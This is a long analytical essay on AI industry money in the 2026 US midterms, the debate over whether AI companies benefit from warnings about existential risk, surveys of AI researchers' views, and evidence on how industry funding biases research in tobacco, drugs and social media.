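Some opponents of new rules say that existing liability law is enough, because a company that harms people can already expect a lawsuit. Liability works reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and it lets courts deal with harms that actually happen, so legislators don't have to guess at them in advance. But it fails for the largest disasters, as it did for leaded gasoline, because the damage can far exceed what a company is able to pay.

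### The November elections

By the time of the general election, both networks had largely stopped spending on close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the people he interviewed thought the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Leading the Future instead said that money was more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations are plausible, and focusing on primaries would have been sensible even for a popular industry.

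NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results as they stood when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |
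| Notable result | Darline Graham lost a Senate seat in South Carolina | Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel won House seats |

Leading the Future has the higher win rate, 85 percent to 59 percent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Graham's defeat was the worst of these, because Trump had carried her state by 18 points in 2024.

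Public First can point to Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Democrats won in most places that year, including some where AI groups had spent nothing. Sherrod Brown, the senator Fairshake had helped defeat, won a Senate race in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers.

### Whether public opinion moved

Americans were already wary of AI when the campaign began. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, as Gold reports. In November, according to Weigel, a poll for the public relations firm Edelman found that 32 percent were confident about AI and only 17 percent wanted more of it in everyday life.

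A year later the public seemed, if anything, more worried. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll from mid-September 2026 in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another, 60 percent thought that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, which suggests that most people did not believe the dangers were a hoax. In NBC's exit poll on Election Day, two-thirds of voters said that AI will do society more harm than good.

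The questions differed between these polls, so comparing their results doesn't measure how far opinion moved. People might have been even more worried without the campaign, but there is no sign that it reassured them. Most of the money went on ads that did not discuss AI, and a few meme accounts had to compete with job losses, electricity bills, a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks and a warning from inside Anthropic.

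Trump may have more effect than the ads. On climate change, signals from political leaders seemed to influence concern more than scientific information or the weather did. In the September poll, 17 percent of Trump's 2024 voters said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters. But the poll came out only two days after Trump's posts about a hoax, so it is little evidence of whether Republicans will follow him. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about global warming in the late 1990s, and their views took about ten years to diverge.

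People who worry about AI do not necessarily vote on it. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), published just before the election, says that polls did not yet show voters ranking AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The two findings can both be true, since someone asked only about AI may well call it a major factor but rank it below prices and health care when given a list, much as Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which people oppose for ordinary reasons such as noise and electricity prices.

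Coxon's post probably made the subject more prominent. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research suggested that AI gained more importance in the public's mind in one week of September than in the previous year. The increase may not last, since concern about a risk can fade quickly, as it does when many homeowners drop their insurance soon after a flood.

### Influence on officials

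The industry had more success with people in power, though it is hard to say how much of that success came from its spending. Trump opposes state AI laws, as Leading the Future does. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, was at the White House shortly before Trump publicly backed overriding those laws in November 2025, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. The visit shows that Leamer had access, but not that he influenced the decision. Basu argues that Trump favored rapid development from the start, because it offered him a race with China, a booming stock market and impressive buildings. The industry may have found a president who already agreed with it, just as Kehoe may have already agreed with General Motors when it found him.

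Some of the politicians who took the money have not done what the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, now wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear angry voters more than AI money.

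The campaign also caused trouble for its donors. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

The effect of fear on legislators is the hardest to measure, because bills that nobody introduces leave no record. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, says that Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI. The crypto industry's example makes that believable, but to confirm it someone would have to find legislators who admit they dropped a bill out of fear.

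Stopping a law is also much easier than passing one. A federal law has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded its opponents after the election. With 41 senators or the president on its side, the industry can usually block a federal law even when most of the public wants one. But Leading the Future can't get what it asks for just by blocking bills, because Congress would have to pass a law to override state laws permanently.

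## Whether AI companies profit from warnings about AI

The donors to Leading the Future would gain if the public ignored warnings about AI, but many critics suspect that other AI companies gain when the public believes those warnings.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies rarely issue such warnings about their own products, and critics have offered three explanations. The warnings may work as advertising, because they imply that the software is powerful enough to be worth buying. They may distract from harm that AI is already doing. Or they may lead governments to adopt rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

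Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the charge for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He writes that the tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel asked for more evidence of a present harm, whereas AI executives talk about a future one. Even the nuclear power industry, he writes, always played down its risks. He doubts that the AI executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* against what they called end-of-humanity hype, and so did the editors of *Nature*.

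Investors who dislike regulation say much the same. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about David Sacks, quotes him accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. In May 2025, Sacks had called losing control of AI and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that nothing justified so much alarm. He and Kayser-Bril want opposite remedies, since Kayser-Bril objects that the warnings weakened regulation and Sacks objects that they will produce too much of it.

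### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profiteers can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups didn't need to work together, and a politician could please both while mentioning only the Baptists' argument.

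The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from startups and free software. He added that people who earn a salary or receive grants for criticizing AI are probably bootleggers too. Andreessen also had a financial stake, because his firm invests in the startups he wanted to protect. The firm later became a main donor to Leading the Future.

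Yandle's model explains how a law can win support, but not whether the danger is real. DuPont behaved rather like a bootlegger when it backed international limits on CFCs, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer. The model suggests checking what a company lobbies for. Bootleggers gain only if the law passes, so a company that wants to use regulation against its competitors should be lobbying for strict rules.

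### Warnings as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release, which brought OpenAI far more attention than a program of that quality would normally get, and some researchers called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing.

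Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement. The publicity may have helped, but Microsoft's engineers could judge the technology for themselves. OpenAI's biggest commercial success, ChatGPT, attracted about 100 million users in two months without any claim that it was too dangerous to release.

GPT-2 also became a standard example for people who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post from December 2026, a skeptical programmer complains of hearing "this song since 2019". In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody paused and no catastrophe followed.

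Neither case is a failed forecast like Paul Ehrlich's famines. OpenAI said that people might misuse GPT-2, and the machine-written spam it feared arrived a few years later with better models. The letter's signers wanted a pause because they thought nobody understood the risks, and they did not predict that the next model would cause a disaster. But skeptics can fairly reply that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. Some recent warnings have dates, such as Jacob Coxon's remark about the end of the decade.

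Suspicion grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But many people expected the warning to hurt the sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks arranging the sale might accept a lower price or postpone it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares that year because, with so much happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

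The sale went ahead on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and trading opened at $111.50. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders together owned shares worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price. The warnings clearly didn't scare investors away, but it's harder to say whether they attracted any, because Anthropic also had fast-growing sales and some of the best models.

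Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that Anthropic spent 80 of the 261 pages of its prospectus on risks and only 48 on describing its business. The long risk section is weak evidence of advertising, since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. The prospectus is more revealing where Anthropic writes that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". Anthropic may profit from customers' fear of AI if they think its own AI is safer, just as a carmaker with a reputation for safety benefits when drivers worry about crashes.

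On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check this, and that the products already on sale had come out on time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent that morning, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

Caution has also had drawbacks for Anthropic. Amodei said the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, though this too is the company's own account. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that the US Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that a judge temporarily blocked the label on March 26. The dispute was over limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, so it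 shows that the company's rules can lose it customers, but it isn't much evidence about the effect of its warnings.

Some of the people most worried about AI also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says Anthropic's leaders warn in public about AI that improves itself but boast to investors that such AI is their "competitive advantage" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic attracts investors by telling them what its AI can do, as any company would, and the danger does little to attract them.

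### Attention to present harms

The claim about distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various kinds of harm and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those harms were.

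People who read headlines about extinction became more worried about it. They rated AI's ability to cause such a disaster 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. They did not become less worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

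One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

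The experiments measured worry, and people can worry about two things at once. Newspapers and legislatures are more limited, since a committee can't discuss deepfakes during a morning it spends on extinction. Five headlines read in one sitting may also have less effect than years of news. So Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make the public complacent, but they don't show whether it distracts politicians.

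Kayser-Bril focuses mainly on politicians. He notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies wanted to weaken the AI Act, a European law then under negotiation, and says von der Leyen pushed to do so a few months later.

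The law's history doesn't fit this very well. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 with its rules against present harms, such as discrimination. The Act also included extra duties, absent from the Commission's 2021 draft, for makers of the most powerful models. Concern about future dangers was probably one reason for those duties. The Commission did propose loosening the Act, but its main proposal came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

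He is more convincing about Elon Musk, who signed the letter asking for a pause in the same month that he registered a new AI company. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it, and many of its signatories were academics with no AI company to protect.

### What the companies lobbied for

Rules can shut out smaller competitors because some of the costs of complying are the same for every company. In a hypothetical case where testing and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual sales could easily absorb the expense, but one with $30 million would probably close.

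Altman seemed to ask for rules of this kind in May 2023, when he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI. But Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's strictest category. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company trying to use regulation against its rivals would be unlikely to oppose the strictest rules proposed. SB 1047 would also have done little to hold back startups, since it covered hardly any of them.

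The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that companies first persuaded the government to follow their lead on AI safety and then fought SB 1047 as hard as they could. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains how safety work can help companies avoid binding rules. A company tests its models and promises extra precautions if one becomes dangerous enough. It presents the tests as rigorous, which suggests that its promises are sufficient. But when a legislature proposes a law, the company says that the science of testing is still too young. OpenAI called such testing "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

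Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a small fire to stop a larger one. They don't say the tests are useless, and the companies' two claims are compatible, since a crude test can be better than none and still be a poor basis for a detailed law. Yew and Judge also quote the companies without showing that these statements changed any legislator's mind. But their account fits the record better than Andreessen's account of the companies as bootleggers, because the companies appear to have wanted weak rules for everyone.

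Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 lukewarm support, is a partial exception. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the companies' evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would do little to keep competitors out. The bill would also override some state laws, which would suit almost every AI company, including those behind Leading the Future. Anthropic said it would rewrite this part, which it called "not precise enough".

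Anthropic's other proposals are stricter. In August 2026, Sacks objected to a plan, backed by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a new body to test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted it would become "pure regulatory capture". Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic would have to wait too, but a company in the lead has the most to gain from a rule that stops others from overtaking it. The argument about capture is therefore stronger for these proposals than for anything the companies supported in 2023 or 2024.

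### People who warned before they had a stake

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who used to write the blog Slate Star Codex, rejects all three explanations as "clearly false". He argues that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951, long before the AI industry existed, that machines might eventually take control.

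This is good evidence that the founders believed what they said at first, but people can later use a sincere belief to their own advantage. Altman's warnings softened as OpenAI grew. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he didn't return to the subject in earnest until 2026. A frightening mission may also have helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers in its early years, when it couldn't match Google's resources.

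Most executives of the largest technology companies have played down the dangers of AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. If warnings sold AI, one would expect more of the industry's leaders to give them. Perhaps warnings help a small company that wants attention more than a large one that wants to avoid regulation, but Anthropic is no longer small and still gives them.

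Hoping to sell more AI also can't explain why some people gave up a job or risked money to speak freely about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how it affected the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later stopped requiring former employees to sign such agreements to keep their shares.

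### Who pays for the warnings

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI and depends on donations. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, sides with Sacks and lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. The grants include more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's group and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, whose poll found strong support for SB 1047. The fund also recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI laws.

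The fund is associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another major donor to work on AI risk, also invested in that round. Amuse on X argues that groups presenting themselves as independent therefore share funders with the company they warn about. It also reports that staff at such groups were among the first to share Coxon's resignation post, within minutes, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

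Readers of these groups' work should know that Tallinn, who funds them, owns shares in Anthropic. It is less clear how he would profit from the donations. Many of the groups want Anthropic to slow down, which would probably make his shares less valuable, so a donor who cared only about his investment would spend the money differently.

The people who receive the grants have a more ordinary interest, since their funding depends on the risk seeming serious. The grants are tiny beside the founders' $150 billion, but a salary can matter as much to the person who lives on it as shares do to an executive. In 2023 the Washington Post reported on the donors behind AI safety student groups at universities such as Stanford, and Price quotes the article's critics, who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Some people also have a reputation to protect, since an author whose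 book says that everyone will die can't easily change his mind in public.

### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether the concern extends beyond executives and advocates. Tallinn's fund and Moskovitz's foundation paid for the best known, by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers said in October 2023 about the long-run effects of AI. All had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The table shows, for each question, how many put the chance of a terrible outcome at 10 percent or more.

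| What the researchers estimated | Share who said at least 10 percent |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, from AI that can do every task better than people | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at any time | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% |

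The last question describes only one way AI could cause extinction, which can't be more likely than AI causing extinction at any time. Yet more people gave the narrower possibility at least a 10 percent chance. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. But a specific story may also make a disaster seem more likely, as with the business students who would pay more to insure one flight than a whole trip.

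In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, because it treats them as prophets and leaves them no room to raise other concerns. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers, and 3,718 of them answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which many people would count as part of the same fear. About 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs.

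The two results are compatible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median answer to the first question in the table, and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Among Grace and colleagues' respondents, 68 percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and more than half said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

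Many researchers in the first survey thought the danger of extinction was more than negligible, and few in the second ranked it first. These findings are compatible, but advocates can cite the first survey to argue that researchers fear extinction, and critics can cite the second to argue that they don't. Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and about 8 percent of those UCL contacted, so either sample may differ from the field.

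### Whether researchers agree with their employers

The UCL survey suggests that researchers at companies don't share the alarm more than academics do, though they might be expected to if companies were behind it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the 3 percent figure was about the same in universities and in industry. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent).

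Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and compared the answers of academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers. For the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. For the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, the averages were 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71, in the same order.

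People in industry seem slightly less worried than academics, but the gap is only 0.3 and could easily be due to chance because Field's groups are so small. The averages are consistent with only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much too large to be chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

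Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were also less concerned, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their skepticism. Equally, people who were already worried may have read more about the subject. Comparisons between employers have the same problem, because worried people may choose safety work, and someone who becomes frightened at an AI company may leave and no longer count toward its average. The industry category also combines people at Anthropic with people at companies that publicly dismiss the danger. To find out whether a paycheck changes researchers' beliefs, someone would have to survey the same people before and after they changed jobs.

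## How to measure an interest's influence and how far to discount a claim

When people who share an interest also share an opinion, the interest may have changed their minds, or they may have acquired the interest because they already held the opinion. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish these cases, but each can mislead in a different way.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
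|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | What a company knew and intended | Lawyers or journalists may have picked unrepresentative documents |
| Funding compared with conclusions | That the two go together | The funder may have chosen people who already agreed |
| A change of position when profits change | Motive | New evidence may have arrived at the same time |
| Lobbying statistics | Effect on laws | Companies may lobby hardest against bills already in trouble |
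| Experiments | Effect on beliefs | People may react differently in ordinary life, or soon forget |

Exxon's memos show what its scientists told its managers about warming, but not whether its advertisements persuaded anyone. DuPont reversed its position on CFCs after new evidence emerged, but that evidence also changed its interests. The estimate of lobbying's effect on the Waxman-Markey bill depends on a model. Experiments that randomly assign messages to readers rule out most rival explanations, but they usually measure beliefs only minutes later.

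### Two drafts of a review

In 1997 the cigarette maker Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review the possible causes of sudden infant death syndrome. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares his drafts, which came to light through lawsuits. Sullivan first concluded that smoking during pregnancy and smoke in the air after birth were each independent risk factors. He then received comments from the company's scientific executives and met with them. In the version he published in 2001, he called the effect of smoke after birth "less well established". He disclosed that Philip Morris had paid for the review, but not that its executives had helped shape it.

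Sullivan may have found the comments persuasive, since scientists often revise a draft after criticism. But nobody reading the published article could have known to ask him about the comments.

A lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of a company's innocence. Bero points out in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that few industries have had to release papers on the scale that tobacco companies have. Companies can also learn to create fewer incriminating documents. In a 1986 memo, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson advised that an affiliated company should "cease producing information" abroad that might help plaintiffs.

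### Reviews of passive smoking

Without documents, researchers can still compare who paid for a piece of work with what it concluded. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking is harmful. Two assessors rated the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and 29 of those were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

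Barnes and Bero then allowed for each article's quality, topic and year, and for whether other scientists had reviewed it before publication. Only ties to the industry predicted the conclusion that passive smoking was harmless, with an odds ratio of 88.4. (The 95 percent confidence interval was very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5.)

An odds ratio divides one group's odds of an event by another's, and the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 88 therefore does not mean 88 times as likely. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials (92 percent) favored the sponsor's product when industry alone paid, compared with 85 of 106 (80 percent) when industry shared the cost with others. The odds ratio is 2.9, although 92 percent is only 1.15 times 80 percent. Bero mistakes an odds ratio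 for a ratio of probabilities in a later account of the passive smoking study, describing reviews that found no harm as about 90 times more likely to have industry funding.

The association is still very large, but it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had accepted industry money or participated in industry-sponsored events, so a sincere skeptic whom a company invited to a conference because of his earlier articles would count. Readers have reason to discount such a review even if its author is sincere, because a company that invites only skeptics will get reassuring reviews whether or not smoke is harmful.

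### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products, so there are far more studies to compare. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers. Together, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to have favorable results when the manufacturer sponsored them, and 1.34 times as likely to have favorable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 independent trials had favorable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

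Poor methods did not explain the difference, since sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rates the evidence about results as moderate in quality and the evidence about conclusions as low.

Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would be real. The pattern also does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, of 11 studies of the question in surgery, five found an association and six did not.

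The ratios for tobacco and for drugs measure different things, but the gap between the two industries is large. One likely reason is that researchers running a drug trial have to count patients, while a reviewer can choose which studies to stress. A single discount for "industry science" would be much too harsh on drug trials or much too lenient on tobacco reviews.

### Public comments on AI rules

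American agencies generally must invite public comment before issuing a rule. Some researchers worry that AI companies could use their comments to swamp regulators with technical information that only the companies have, which is called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited.

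Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of the same length, trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Just 38 commenters, of several kinds, made 55 percent of all the citations to a commenter's own work.

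This is evidence against information capture through public comments. Tran and colleagues add that it fits badly with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy. However, a company can describe its own systems at length without citing anything, so counting citations can miss the information that regulators lack. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of businesses. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a count of citations in public comments leaves out.

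The study does not measure whether the comments changed any rules. Even a rule that gives an industry what it asked for may not result from capture, since regulators might have reached the same view on their own.

### Influence without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can shape what scientists learn about their products without anyone faking a result. The simplest way is to leave unfavourable findings unpublished. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

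Researchers can also set a different standard of proof for good news than for bad. In a paper on how Facebook might improve well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if its *p*-value was below 0.1. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) A later study by Meta and academics found that people who left the platform before the 2020 election were less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a *p*-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of effects tested raised this to 0.076, which the researchers did not count as significant, though it would have met the standard in the well-being paper.

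The stricter standard was better science, and different people worked on the two papers, so the inconsistency may not have been deliberate. But a reader who saw only the published conclusions would still get too favorable a picture.

During the same election study, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which it had not disclosed when the first papers came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. Meta had an obvious reason to be careful around an election even without a study, but the measures still made the results a poor guide to how the platform normally works.

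Outsiders often can't check such findings because the company owns the data. Researchers in one program waited almost two years for data from Facebook, and had written several papers before they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues picked these examples to make a case, and most concern social media rather than AI, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. As academics who study technology, they would also benefit from the access to data that they recommend. They want journals to enforce disclosure of company ties and to require independent ethical approval for companies' experiments on people, but they don't want to ban collaboration with companies.

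### How funding selects scientists

Funding can bias a field even if it never changes a scientist's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives an example from heart medicine. In the 1970s many doctors thought that drugs to steady an irregular heartbeat would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea, but he warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth was more enthusiastic and judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

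Drug companies funded researchers who were enthusiastic about the drugs. When one of them, R. A. Winkle, noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after he began working with the companies, kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

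Holman and Bruner built a computer model to find out whether selection alone could produce this result. It works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug, after which 45 percent of patients recover, with no treatment, after which 50 percent do. They don't know these figures.
2. Each scientist has a method of judging recovery, and some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. In each round, the scientists test whichever option they think is better, usually on 50 to 100 patients. They share the results and revise their beliefs.
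4. Now and then a scientist leaves. A newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods flatter the drug.

The money doesn't affect what any scientist believes about a given set of results. But suppose half the scientists use flattering methods and everyone tests 75 patients a round. Newcomers will then copy each half equally often. If the company pays each scientist in the flattering half to test 100 more a round, that half will test 175 of every 250 patients, and 70 percent of newcomers will learn its methods.

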